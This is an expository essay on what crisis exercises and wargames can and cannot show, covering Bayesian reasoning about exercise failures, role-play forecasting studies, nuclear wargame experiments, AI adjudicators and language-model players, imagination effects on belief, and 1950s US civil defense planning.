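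Such findings are misleading when the game's design causes the problem they describe. Rubel imagines two games in which several littoral combat ships, small warships for coastal waters, are lost. One game tests the ships' defenses. In the other, the umpires sink ships on purpose to see how commanders handle reports of the losses. An analyst who added up the losses from both games would think the ship more vulnerable than the evidence warrants.

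Sponsors can also ignore a real gap that an exercise reveals. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese naval staff played through their plan, and someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during the raid on the island. The plan relied on surprise, and there was no time to write another. American carriers were waiting in the direction such an ambush would come from, but the planners had not even ordered more searches there.

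Finding no gap in a plan during an exercise is weaker evidence than finding one, because players test only the parts of the plan that their scenario involves.

### How people respond, and how often

An exercise can support claims about behavior only if its players have knowledge and incentives similar to those of the people they represent. It also needs several groups of players, because a single group may follow its most forceful member. Rubel found that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. In Cold War games, American players often lost groups of amphibious ships because they had left them in exposed positions. Nobody would die, no subordinate was there to protest, and players didn't have to plan for anything after the last move. Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, used three games at RAND to consider how a game's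 structure affects its players' decisions, and how escalation in games differs from escalation in real crises. Experiments can show how much such differences matter by comparing players' choices with what people later do.

Some lessons from exercises depend less on the players' state of mind. Thomas Schelling, an economist who took part in many crisis games, told WGBH that speed often mattered more than scale. A platoon available within 24 hours could do what would later take a company, and after 72 hours even a company might not be enough. Other analysts can examine this reasoning without trusting the players. But umpires decided what a platoon could achieve, so the lesson partly reflects what the umpires believed.

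Organizers need many runs under the same rules, with players from a defined population, to estimate how responses are distributed. Most wargames take place once. A single run that ends in failure is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Even 20 independent runs with six failures leave a range of about 12% to 54%.

Chance can dominate a single run. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small fleet crippled a larger one after five lucky rolls in a row, each with a one-in-five chance. The odds against that are about 3,000 to 1. Analysts would recognize the result as a fluke over a thousand runs, but a single game gives them no other results to compare it with.

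Pooling findings from several games does not necessarily strengthen the evidence. Rubel describes a large military organization that gave more weight to a finding the more often it came up. Its system mostly recorded comments from senior experts, and the same experts attended successive games, so one person's opinion could count as several findings. He advises analysts to collect the different gaps that games reveal and to attach no meaning to how often each one recurs.

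Human behavior is no easier to quantify in advance. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of wargaming at RAND, the organization's mathematicians and social scientists built rival Cold War games in the 1950s, and the mathematicians' version failed because they could not turn human behavior into useful and accurate figures. Rubel accepts that researchers can get valid statistics from simple games run many times. But those statistics describe the players in those games, and according to RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), a wargame cannot prove a theory because there are too many doubts about whether game results carry over to reality.

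### What one failure is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a government can or cannot coordinate its response to an AI-driven attack within 48 hours. Suppose also that the government would fail an exercise 90% of the time if it cannot coordinate and 30% of the time if it can, since even a capable government may send inexperienced players. Out of 200 governments, half of them capable, 90 incapable ones and 30 capable ones would fail. Because 90 of these 120 failures come from incapable governments, one failure raises the probability that the government cannot coordinate from 50% to 75%. A success would have lowered that probability to 12.5%. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.9/0.3, or 3.

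The same failure does not show whether an attack is coming. Officials would quarrel over their legal powers just as often if an AI catastrophe were a year away as if it were never going to happen. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and an analyst who estimated a 1% annual chance of attack before the exercise should keep that estimate afterwards.

The exercise does change the probability of an unmanaged disaster, which requires both an attack and a government that cannot coordinate. Before the exercise this was 1% × 50%, or 0.5% a year, and afterwards it is 1% × 75%, or 0.75%. The 75% is conditional on an attack, whereas the 0.75% is an unconditional probability for next year and depends on the 1% figure, which the exercise did not supply. An analyst who put the probability of an attack at 0.01% a year would go from 0.005% to 0.0075%, so the two estimates would still differ by a factor of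 100, as they did before the exercise.

A failed exercise can sometimes be evidence about how likely an attack is, because a government that cannot coordinate in a crisis may also be bad at supervising AI developers. Suppose the yearly risk of an attack is 1.2% under an incapable government and 0.8% under a capable one. If the failed exercise raises the probability that the government is incapable from 50% to 75%, the estimated yearly risk rises from 1% to 1.1%. But the analyst would need separate evidence that governments that coordinate poorly face a higher risk of attack.

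If the designers decide in advance that the response will fail, it fails 100% of the time whether or not the government is capable. The likelihood ratio for coordination is then also 1, and the analyst's estimate stays at 50%. Rubel explains how this can happen without bad faith. In what he calls freely assessed games, umpires decide the results of the players' moves instead of following fixed rules. If the sponsor needs a certain situation by the afternoon, the umpires may choose results that lead to it. Rubel argues that such games can still expose defects in a plan but cannot show who would win.

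Fixing an outcome in advance undermines only the findings that depend on it. If designers decide that the attack will succeed but leave officials free to respond, a failure to coordinate is still informative. Failure in a very hard scenario reveals almost as little as a failure fixed in advance. If incapable governments would fail 99% of the time and capable ones 95%, a failure raises the estimated probability that the government is incapable only from 50% to 51%.

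The 90% and 30% failure rates are hard to measure because doing so would take exercises with many governments whose real abilities were known from actual crises. The rate for capable governments matters most. If they fail 80% of the time because the players are substitutes or the exercise moves too fast, one failure raises the estimate only to 53%. With the original rates, an independent second failure would raise the estimate from 75% to 90%, but a second failure in an exercise with the same designers, experts and scenario might add almost nothing.

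An analyst also needs a reason to start from even odds. Those odds may reflect only ignorance, like the even odds that a pundit in *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) gives on a match between two obscure teams that have never met. An analyst who started at 10% would reach 25% after one failed exercise, not 75%. The exercise provides only the likelihood ratio, so readers who see only the final figure can't tell how much of it came from the starting estimate.

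Playing through an attack can also make it seem more likely. In a 1964 exchange with Schelling, the RAND analyst Robert Levine worried that players would come to see a plausible scenario as probable because they had experienced it and none of the alternatives. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts the exchange, which RAND republished in 1991. Written scenarios can lead to a related mistake. Betz criticizes a study that examined 162 scenarios of the world's energy future and concluded that some renewable sources were "more likely" than others to play an important role. The scenarios were not a random sample of possible futures, so the proportion of them with a given outcome was not the probability of that outcome. Metis' *Worst Cases II* (2026), a study of threats to European security, avoids this mistake by presenting its five scenarios as conditional pathways and leaving their probability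 open.

### What the designers put in

A common objection to exercises is that they contain only what their designers put in, so no one can learn anything new about the world from them. The philosopher of science John Norton makes a similar argument about thought experiments, in which a scientist imagines an experiment and reasons out the result. In *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2002), he argues that these are ordinary arguments in vivid form and perform "no epistemic magic". In his view, whatever we learn about nature from them was already in their premises, which came from experience.

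Norton's main reason is that scientists can use thought experiments reliably, even though some give false results. He infers that good thought experiments must have some feature people can recognize. He thinks this feature is their logical form, which also distinguishes good arguments from bad ones.

Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, gives an example from special relativity, which holds that moving objects shrink in their direction of motion. Someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot of the same size, and then sends the rod toward the slot at an angle. Seen from the plate, the moving rod has shrunk and passes through easily. Seen from the rod, the slot moves and shrinks, so the rod seems unable to pass. The shrinking seems unreal only because of a hidden, mistaken assumption that the rod and the slot are parallel from both points of view. Norton finds this assumption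 by writing out the argument line by line.

After an exercise, organizers can check the premises behind each conclusion. For example, the conclusion that a government cannot coordinate within 48 hours might rest on the premises that the players knew what real ministers would know, that the lawyers had read the relevant statute, and that the umpires let messages through at a realistic speed. If any of these is false, the players' vivid memory of the exercise is no reason to keep the conclusion.

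Norton's opponents think that thought experiments can do more. James Robert Brown argues that a few of them give direct insight into the laws of nature, somewhat as eyesight lets us perceive objects. Tamar Szabó Gendler argues that they can show people which of their concepts to repair, and that a bare argument cannot. Norton asks Brown and Gendler how anyone would know when this extra power was working, since almost everyone makes the wrong repair in the rod and slot case. *Norton and the Logic of Thought Experiments* (2016) argues that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never justifies a thought experiment in any deep sense. That is a serious problem for his general theory, but it doesn't undermine the practical advice to write out the premises.

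The objection is strongest against computer simulations. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments*, argue that even simulations that use random numbers only draw conclusions from the assumptions built into them. A catastrophe model that generates 2,000 pandemics is one such simulation. *Why computer simulations are not inferences* replies that simulations are better understood as surrogate experiments, which researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system. On either view, the result depends on how well the model represents the real thing.

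Exercises differ because people take part in them. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?* (2024) describes wargames as immersive thought experiments in which players draw on their own experience and knowledge. Even if Norton's account is right, the players supply some of the premises. An official may know that two agencies' radios are incompatible, or may refuse an order that the designers expected everyone to obey.

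The economist Mary Morgan explains in *Experiments versus models* (2005) why this freedom matters. A mathematical model can surprise its builder, who can then trace the result back to the assumptions. An experiment on people can also confound the researcher by producing behavior that existing theory does not explain. In 1948 Edward Chamberlin gave participants in a classroom market cards with their price limits and let them bargain. They traded more, at a lower average price, than standard theory predicted, which led him to doubt that markets even tend toward equilibrium. He could not have found this if his rules had forced everyone to trade at the predicted price.

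Morgan calls behavior under such rules "over-tamed". The description fits Project Argus, with its film and fixed timetable, much better than it fits Turning Point. Parke disputes the wider idea that experiments are in principle more informative than simulations, and we may well learn less from a badly run exercise than from a good model. The objection therefore applies to whatever an exercise's designers decided, which usually includes the attack and its physical effects, but not to choices the players were free to make.

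### Paths that nobody had imagined

Schelling thought that games could reveal possibilities that no amount of analysis would. In a 1987 essay quoted in *Thomas Schelling* (2020), he wrote that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An opponent with different aims and information may do one of those things. In the exchange with Levine, Schelling compared the problem to a picture with a hidden face. The person who drew it cannot judge how hard the face is to find without showing the picture to somebody else.

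Schelling's remark is true, but it proves less than he wanted. It shows that a planner needs a second person, who could simply be a critic reading the plan at a desk. A game adds moves and countermoves between people who misunderstand each other, which a critic would find hard to reproduce alone. But a game doesn't help with ideas that would occur to nobody in the room.

When players find a path to catastrophe that nobody had imagined, the analyst should raise the estimate of total risk only if it left too little room for unknown paths. Suppose the analyst put the yearly risk at 1%, with 0.8% for known paths and 0.2% in reserve for unknown ones. If the new path has a probability of 0.1%, it comes out of the reserve, and the total stays at 1%. If it has a probability of 0.5%, the reserve was too small, and the total rises to at least 1.3%. An analyst who kept no reserve should add the new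 path's full probability in both cases, because the earlier figure assumed that the list of paths was complete.

How easily an exercise finds a new path can matter more than the path itself. Suppose the paths missing from an analyst's list carry a total risk of 0.1% a year if the list is nearly complete and 1% if it is badly incomplete, and that the two cases are equally likely. The expected risk from unlisted paths is then 0.55% a year. A one-day exercise might have a 60% chance of finding a serious new path if the list is badly incomplete, but only a 10% chance if it is nearly complete. Finding one would raise the probability that the list is badly incomplete from 50% to 86%, and the expected risk from paths missing from the original list to about 0.87% a year.

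By the same calculation, a day's search that found nothing would lower that risk to about 0.38%. An analyst who raises the estimate after each discovery but doesn't lower it after each fruitless search will become more alarmed as exercises accumulate, whatever the true risk. If a new path depends on an ability that the designers invented for the attacker, the players have learned about the scenario rather than the real world, and the estimate should not change until someone verifies that ability.

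## How well exercises predict what people do

Researchers can disguise a past conflict, have people act it out, and check whether the players reach the same decision as the real parties. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, reported the first results of such a test in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002). Green added three more conflicts in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005).

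### Role-play against expert judgment

Green described each conflict with the names changed and listed three to six decisions the parties might have made. Some students read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Others played the parties and argued until they reached a decision, which Green counted as a forecast. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, made forecasts from the same material. Green discarded the answers of anyone who recognized the real case.

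One conflict took place in 1975, when Syria was filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates and cutting the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries were massing troops on the border. The students role-played a meeting called by Saudi Arabia, which could end with Iraq declaring war, Iraq bombing the dam, or Syria releasing more water. In the real dispute, Syria released more water, and nine of the ten role-plays ended the same way.

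The table gives the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

| Conflict | Chance | Students' own judgment | Game theorists | Students in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance sales through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in a new plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
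| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play forecasts were right about twice as often as those of the game theorists, who did no better than students using their own judgment. The averages cover 105 role-plays, 101 forecasts by 23 game theorists and 354 forecasts by students. Green and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, had asked 77 academics, students and practitioners to guess the results, and the median guess was that game theorists would be right 50% of the time and role-play 40%. Experience did not help the game theorists, since those with less than five years in the field got 38% right and the others 29%.

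Repeating the role-play made its predictions more reliable. The most common decision across role-plays of a conflict matched the real decision in seven of eight cases. The game theorists' most common answer was right in three.

Ido Erev and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested in response to the 2002 results that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict. Green therefore chose the three later conflicts to resemble those that game theorists had tried to predict in published work. The game theorists improved from 26% on the earlier conflicts to 39% on the new ones, but role-play still scored 63%. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), Armstrong argued that the original design had favored game theory, so the true gap was probably wider. As far as Green could tell, though, none of the experts had built a formal model. He accepts that critics could fairly call this a test of game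 theorists and not of game theory.

A more serious weakness of the 62% figure is that, for six of the eight conflicts, the list of possible decisions was written after the conflict ended, and a writer who knows the outcome can easily include details that point to it. Every method started from the same descriptions, so hindsight is less likely to explain the gap between methods, unless role-players pick up such hints better than readers do. Scoring also took some judgment. In three of the conflicts, most of the five raters thought that no option fully matched what had happened. On their ten-point scale of usefulness, role-play forecasts averaged 6.6 and game theorists' forecasts 4.3, barely above the 4.1 for options picked at random.

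Eight conflicts is a small sample, and in 2005 Green knew of no comparable tests besides his own and Armstrong's. The result is unlikely to be luck, because if the methods were equally good, there would be only a 1 in 256 chance that role-play would do better in all eight. But Green chose conflicts he could easily find information about, and they may not be typical.

These results support claims about how people in given roles tend to respond, which is one of the five kinds of claim that people draw from exercises. In all eight cases the dispute was already under way, the parties were known, and a short list covered most of what they might do. But officials responding to an AI-driven attack might not know who the other party was. In the same line of research, experts who systematically listed similar past conflicts and their outcomes also did better than chance, though not as well as the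 students in role-play.

### Officials and students

Armstrong advised in *Role Playing* (2001) that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. Green's students nevertheless did well playing nurses, football team owners and Iraqi officials, perhaps because each role had clear interests. Decisions about nuclear weapons seem to depend more on who is playing.

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses the records of 26 American wargames in which senior officials took part between 1958 and 1972. The players decided against nuclear attacks, mostly because they feared retaliation, thought conventional weapons would work better, or worried about their reputations. Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious. Studying only the students would have made American leaders seem readier to use nuclear weapons than the officials'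 own games suggest.

The political scientist Jan Ludvik, reviewing Pauly's work in *Article Review 120* (2019), accepts the contrast between officials and students but considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable. Ludvik also notes that Pauly reports little about many of the scenarios. Pauly describes one only as a "Poland crisis". If that scenario had Soviet troops putting down an uprising, as they did in Hungary in 1956, hardly anyone would have expected an American nuclear strike, so the players' restraint would not be much of a finding.

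No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so the officials' games agree with the historical record, but predicting restraint every time would have done as well. Written scenarios agree with the record much less. *Politically unthinkable* asks why nuclear use is frequent in scenarios when dozens of real wars and crises involving nuclear states have included none. This may be partly because planners often write scenarios to show why they need a particular weapon, which requires someone in the story to use it.

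### Wargames run as experiments

Pauly's 26 games had different scenarios and players, so it is hard to say why any two of them ended differently. In an experimental wargame, many groups play the same scenario while the researchers randomly vary one or two facts.

The International Crisis Wargame is one of the largest of these. Over about two years, 580 people played it in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed state in a dispute with its neighbor. The organizers told some teams that they had a cyberweapon that could disable the neighbor's nuclear command system. They told others that the neighbor had such a weapon against them, and told the remaining teams both or neither. Each team wrote a response plan. The teams had no opponent or adjudicator, which made their plans easy to compare.

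No team used nuclear weapons in the milder of the two scenarios, but 9% did in the other, where the neighbor invaded. The figure was 21% among teams that had the cyberweapon and no weakness of their own, 11% among teams with both, and zero among the rest. These results contradict a common theory that a state will strike first if it fears losing control of its arsenal. Teams that had only the weakness mostly said it made them more restrained, while the cyberweapon encouraged attacks on the neighbor's nuclear forces.

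If the four groups were about equal in size, only about nine teams used nuclear weapons. But if the cyberweapon had made no difference, the chance that all nine would be in the half that had it would be below 1 in 500. Because teams were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the cyberweapon changed what these players did. It does not show that a fifth of real governments would do the same, because the designers described a more effective weapon than they thought likely to exist and, unlike Green, had no real decision to compare with the players' choices.

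Another experiment, *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023), tested whether smaller, more precise nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. The researchers analyzed 425 online games with three players each, some of them recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In 216 of the games, the two nuclear-armed players had the smaller weapons as well as large ones. The researchers also presented similar situations in a survey, where having the smaller weapons made escalation more likely. The effect was weaker in the games. In both, people used small weapons in place of large ones.

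So people may give one answer when asked what they would do and another when they have to play it out. There is some reason to trust the game more, since a player who has spent several rounds building cities has something to lose, but that player can lose only points. We also have no real nuclear decision to check either method against.

### How an adjudicator can determine the result

The International Crisis Wargame had no adjudicator, and fixed rules settled every move in Reddie and Goldblum's game, but most crisis exercises need someone to decide what the players' actions achieve. Prussian officers tried to do this with rigid rules for calculating the results of battles. Hanley (2017) recounts in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* that wargaming spread to other countries after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870, and that methods relying on the game director's judgment became more popular.

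A ruling usually begins when a player proposes an action and gives reasons why it should work. The adjudicator judges how difficult it is, sometimes rolls a die, and announces the result, which becomes the situation everyone faces on the next move. If the adjudicator rules that a hospital's backup network has failed, the players may spend the afternoon on evacuations. After a different ruling, they might have worked on restoring computers instead, and the organizers would have drawn different lessons.

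Stephen Downes-Martin, who taught at the US Naval War College, calls adjudicators "dominant players" in *Adjudication* (2013) and rejects the assumption that they are impartial controllers. He argues that common methods become unreliable on new problems for which there is little experience or data. An AI catastrophe is such a problem. He also faults designers for treating players' decisions as a game's main product, when the reasoning behind them is more worth keeping. In *Your boss, players and sponsor* (2012), he warns that the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor can all damage a game's quality.

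*Thumb on the scale* (Daniel Epstein, 2026) measured how much adjudication alone can change. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine scripted games about the Hugging Face break-in, kept the actions and die rolls the same, and changed only who ruled on them. Under the rulebook, a player who claimed a 60% chance of success faced a difficulty of (100 − 60)/5 + 1, or 9, on a 20-sided die, adjusted up or down by as many as three points depending on how many arguments there were for and against the action.

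In one case, a roll of 10 plus a bonus of 2 under the rulebook beat the required 9, and the action succeeded. Epstein then gave the same action and roll to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and let it set the difficulty. The model set the difficulty at 12 and added no bonus, so the action failed.

AI judges sometimes contradicted their own earlier rulings. When a judge ruled on the same actions a second time, it changed 3 to 6% of the outcomes if it had to start from the rulebook's number, and 14 to 16% if it set its own number. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. Because the reversals went in both directions, the number of successes rose by only eight, so checking the success rate alone would have shown little change.

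Some of the exercise's published findings changed too. One was that the next generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work. This finding, which depended on only 15 rulings, held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the count changed again whenever a judge repeated its rulings. Another finding, which depended on 190 rulings, held in all nine games the first time each adjudicator ruled and fell to eight in only one repeat.

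Epstein advises organizers to count how many rulings each conclusion depends on. Suppose a government fails to coordinate only if five rulings all go against it, and each ruling has a 15% chance of being different if made on another day. If the rulings are independent, the chance that all five would come out the same is 0.85^5, or 44%. If each had a 5% chance of being different, the chance would be 77%. The order of the rulings also matters.

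Epstein had no correct answers to compare the rulings with, so he can show that outcomes changed but not which were better. All nine games came from one exercise by his own organization, the Long Game Project. He did not test human umpires, who might be more or less consistent.

### Language models as players

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could play a scenario thousands of times at little cost. That would solve the problem of small samples if the models made the same choices as the people they replace. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) tested this with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams played advisers to an American president during a standoff between a US carrier group and Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same game.

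For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, the newest of the three models. With only 48 human teams, the researchers could have missed some fairly large differences.

The models also reached their decisions differently. Their simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when the researchers instructed them to, which the paper calls a "farcical harmony". Of the teams that acted to calm the crisis on the first move, 65% of expert teams and 86% of GPT-4o's simulated teams acted aggressively on the second. Telling a model that every member of the team was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to its choices. Such models would therefore be poor substitutes for people in an exercise that depends on which officials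 take part.

Models have improved a lot since then, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold more realistic discussions. But a more capable model isn't necessarily a better stand-in for a person, since tired and badly informed ministers make mistakes that a capable model might avoid. Newer models can still behave very differently from the officials in Pauly's records. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No humans played Payne's game, so the scenario may account for part of the difference.

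### How imagining an event changes beliefs

An exercise can change what participants believe even if it predicts nothing. Psychologists have found some support for Robert Levine's worry that playing through a scenario makes it seem likely.

Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. He reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that people who had imagined a candidate winning then thought that outcome more likely than did people who had imagined the opponent winning. He found a similar effect when people imagined a college football team having a good or a bad season.

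Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982), in *Self-relevant scenarios as mediators of likelihood estimates and compliance*, asked people to imagine events such as being arrested or winning a contest, and these people then thought the events more likely to happen to them. The researchers also visited homeowners to discuss cable television, which was new in the area. Later, 47.4% of those who had imagined themselves enjoying it subscribed, compared with 19.5% of those who had only heard about its benefits. Imagining the service may have made it more attractive as well as making subscribing seem more likely, but the result suggests that imagining something can affect what people pay for as well as what they expect.

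Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues described an invented disease to students and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Imagining it made students who had read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, think they were more likely to catch it. It made those who had read about vague symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, think they were less likely to. An exercise might therefore make officials overestimate the chance of an attack that closes hospitals and underestimate the chance of a slow loss of control over AI systems, which is harder to act out.

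In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of this research, Derek Koehler argued that people become more confident in a hypothesis whenever a task requires them to treat it as true temporarily, because they then interpret the evidence from that point of view and find it hard to stop. Imagining an event and explaining how it could come about both have this effect. Crisis exercises ask people to do both, often for a whole day.

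Later work supports the general finding but narrows it. Karl Szpunar and Daniel Schacter (2013) had people imagine future encounters either once or several times. Repetition made pleasant and unpleasant encounters seem more plausible, but not neutral ones. In most of the experiments, students spent a few minutes on the task, so the effect of a day-long exercise on experienced officials could be larger or smaller.

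Suppose an official enters an exercise believing there is a 1% chance of an attack next year and that it would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million. During the exercise, the official discovers that nobody has the authority to cut off the network and sensibly raises the estimated cost to $30 billion, so the expected loss becomes $300 million. If the official also leaves thinking the chance of an attack is 5%, the expected loss rises to $1.5 billion. This second increase has no basis unless the official also learned something about real attackers.

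Organizers could detect this by asking participants before and after the exercise to estimate the chance of the event and, separately, the damage. Koehler's review suggests a partial remedy of having participants also explain how things might turn out otherwise, which here means describing how the year could pass without an attack.

### Whether exercises improve later performance

Exercises might still be worth holding as training, even when they predict poorly. Edbert Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed 21 studies of how hospitals train staff for mass-casualty incidents and found signs that disaster drills help, but too little rigorous evidence to be sure. Elena Skryabina and colleagues (2017), in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, found that participants generally felt better informed and more confident afterwards. That finding rests mostly on participants'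 own reports, and people who have just spent a day on an exercise may be inclined to think it useful.

Real emergencies are too rare and too varied to compare easily. A hospital that holds many exercises may also have more money and better managers, so a good response to a disaster would not show that the exercises were responsible. Researchers could assign exercises at random and then test everyone in a new simulation, but this would measure performance in simulations rather than in real emergencies.

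The evidence is better for debriefing, the discussion after an exercise. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined results from 46 samples of people and teams and found that debriefing improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups. The tasks ranged well beyond disasters, and many were more routine than a national crisis. Still, the result is a good reason to keep the debriefing when an exercise runs late.

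Lessons from exercises also have to reach the people who make decisions. Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* describes American wargames from the Vietnam era in which the North Vietnamese side countered every American move and the players ended in a quagmire. The results suggested that the United States faced political crisis and had no plausible path to military victory. These games are famous partly because the war unfolded similarly, so a fair test of accuracy would also include games from those years that proved wrong. Pauly told the magazine that the results did not reach the administration. The agency that ran the games reported through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whom President Lyndon Johnson tended to ignore in favor of informal Tuesday lunches with close advisers.

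## Nuclear civil defense, where the exercises were never put to the test

Kesten Green could score his role-plays because the disputes they were based on had already ended. American civil defense planners in the late 1940s had no such outcomes to check their work against. They had to prepare for a war that might involve hundreds of atomic bombs, but only two had ever been used in war, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, three days apart. The US Strategic Bombing Survey had studied both cities in the autumn of 1945, so planners knew a fair amount about what one bomb did to one city, but nothing about what would happen to a country that lost fifty cities in an afternoon.

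### Circles on a map

*Estimating Damage and Casualties from Atomic Bomb Attack* (Cozzens, 1952) describes how planners estimated the effects of an atomic attack. Cozzens was a geographer at the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA), which rejected several technically excellent methods because cities could not afford them. It then devised one simple enough for part-time workers and left each city to apply it.

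City staff began by mapping whatever an attack might destroy or a rescuer might need. The Federal Civil Defense Administration's *Civil Defense Urban Analysis*, a 1953 manual, lists 48 features, including hospitals, bridges, used-car lots and zoos. Staff mapped both the daytime and nighttime populations, because they could differ enormously. One industrial city had fewer than 300 residents but a daytime population of about 60,000.

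Next, they worked out where an enemy would aim by sliding a transparent sheet marked with circles over maps of the city's factories, people and port to find the spot where a bomb would do the most harm. For a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima, they assumed the blast would destroy average buildings within half a mile and irreparably damage those up to a mile away. People would have to leave buildings up to about a mile and a half away during repairs. For other bombs, they scaled these distances by the cube root of the bomb's power, so a bomb eight times as powerful would reach twice as far and cover four times the area. Eight small bombs, well spaced, could therefore wreck twice as much of a city as one large bomb with the same total power.

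To estimate deaths, planners multiplied the number of people at each distance from the explosion by the death rate there. Suppose 40,000 people are within half a mile, 90,000 are in the next half-mile ring and 120,000 are in the ring after that, with death rates of 90%, 50% and 15%. The bomb would kill 36,000 + 45,000 + 18,000, or 99,000 people. Cozzens had staff repeat the calculation with the bomb at each point of a grid, then draw lines through points with equal totals, as on a contour map. After a real attack, headquarters would need only the bomb's size and position to estimate the deaths. If it had exploded over the line marked 12, they would assume 120,000 deaths and send help without waiting for a count.

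Finally, planners asked what each destroyed building had been for. A single police station might house all the police broadcasting equipment, or one electric station might have the only transformer that could connect the city to a distant power source. Planners could learn this before any attack and act on it.

Planners could also learn something unexpected from drawing the maps. The FCDA assumed that damage would be easier to deal with if the bomb missed its target, although it advised cities to test this. In Cozzens's example, the number of uninjured people who needed food and housing was highest when the bomb fell some way from the center of population, because that put more people in the outer rings of damage, where they would survive but lose their homes.

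Some of the inputs came from World War II. The FCDA measured a bomb's power against the bombs dropped on Japan. It knew of no firestorm in an area where buildings covered less than 27% of the ground, so it set the danger level at 20% to be safe. Casualty rates were harder to transfer. Cozzens warned that the Japanese percentages did not apply directly to American cities, which had different buildings and whose people would presumably seek shelter. Besides this assumption about behavior, planners had to assume the number and size of the bombs, the enemy's aim and the length of the warning.

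Planning for the hydrogen bomb meant extrapolating far beyond the evidence. By the cube-root rule, a five-megaton bomb, 250 times as powerful as those dropped on Japan, would damage buildings beyond repair up to 6.3 miles away. The rule did not cover fallout, because the bombs over Japan had exploded high in the air and left little on the ground. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific spread fallout over 7,000 square miles. As Stephen Collier and Andrew Lakoff recount in Limn, defense strategists came to see city-by-city planning as obsolete, and experts began using computers to model how an attack would affect the systems the whole country depended on.

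### Operation Alert

The FCDA held the first national exercise, Operation Alert, in June 1954, mainly for civil defense staff, and repeated it every year until 1961. President Eisenhower took part himself, whereas Vietnam-era wargames may never have reached President Johnson. In June 1955 Eisenhower left the White House by car as some 15,000 federal employees, including nearly all of the cabinet, headed for 31 secret sites. *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (Oakes, 1993) describes the elaborate script, in which bombers struck more than fifty cities, some without warning.

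On the first evening, the FCDA announced 5 million dead, almost 5 million injured and 10 million homeless. Oakes gives larger figures for the same exercise, with 8.2 million dead, 6.5 million injured and 24 million homeless. Both sets of figures depended mainly on the bombs that the designers had chosen to drop, so they did not measure how well anyone had responded.

The public's response varied. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Civil Defense, 1955*, which draws on newspaper reports, says that New Yorkers went indoors for ten minutes, but most drivers and pedestrians in Philadelphia ignored the sirens. Officials in Peoria, Illinois, refused to take part. According to PBS, New York State had threatened fines of up to $500 and a year in jail for anyone who failed to take cover, and police arrested 28 pacifists who sat down outside City Hall. Washington's deputy director of civil defense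 called the exercise a show and lost his job. These responses are weak evidence of how people would behave in a real attack, since people have little reason to take cover when they know no bomb is coming.

The 1956 exercise was more realistic. It lasted seven days and included fallout in the casualty estimates. The scenario gave at least 100 minutes' warning before the first bombs. In Canton, Ohio, Mercy Hospital moved to a field site twenty miles away in under 90 minutes, and the local civil defense director could hardly believe how smoothly it went. But Boy Scouts, Girl Scouts and other volunteers played the patients. Moving a hospital full of sick people might not have left ten minutes to spare before the bombs. By that spring, the head of the FCDA, Val Peterson, had conceded that long-range missiles would cut the warning to a few minutes.

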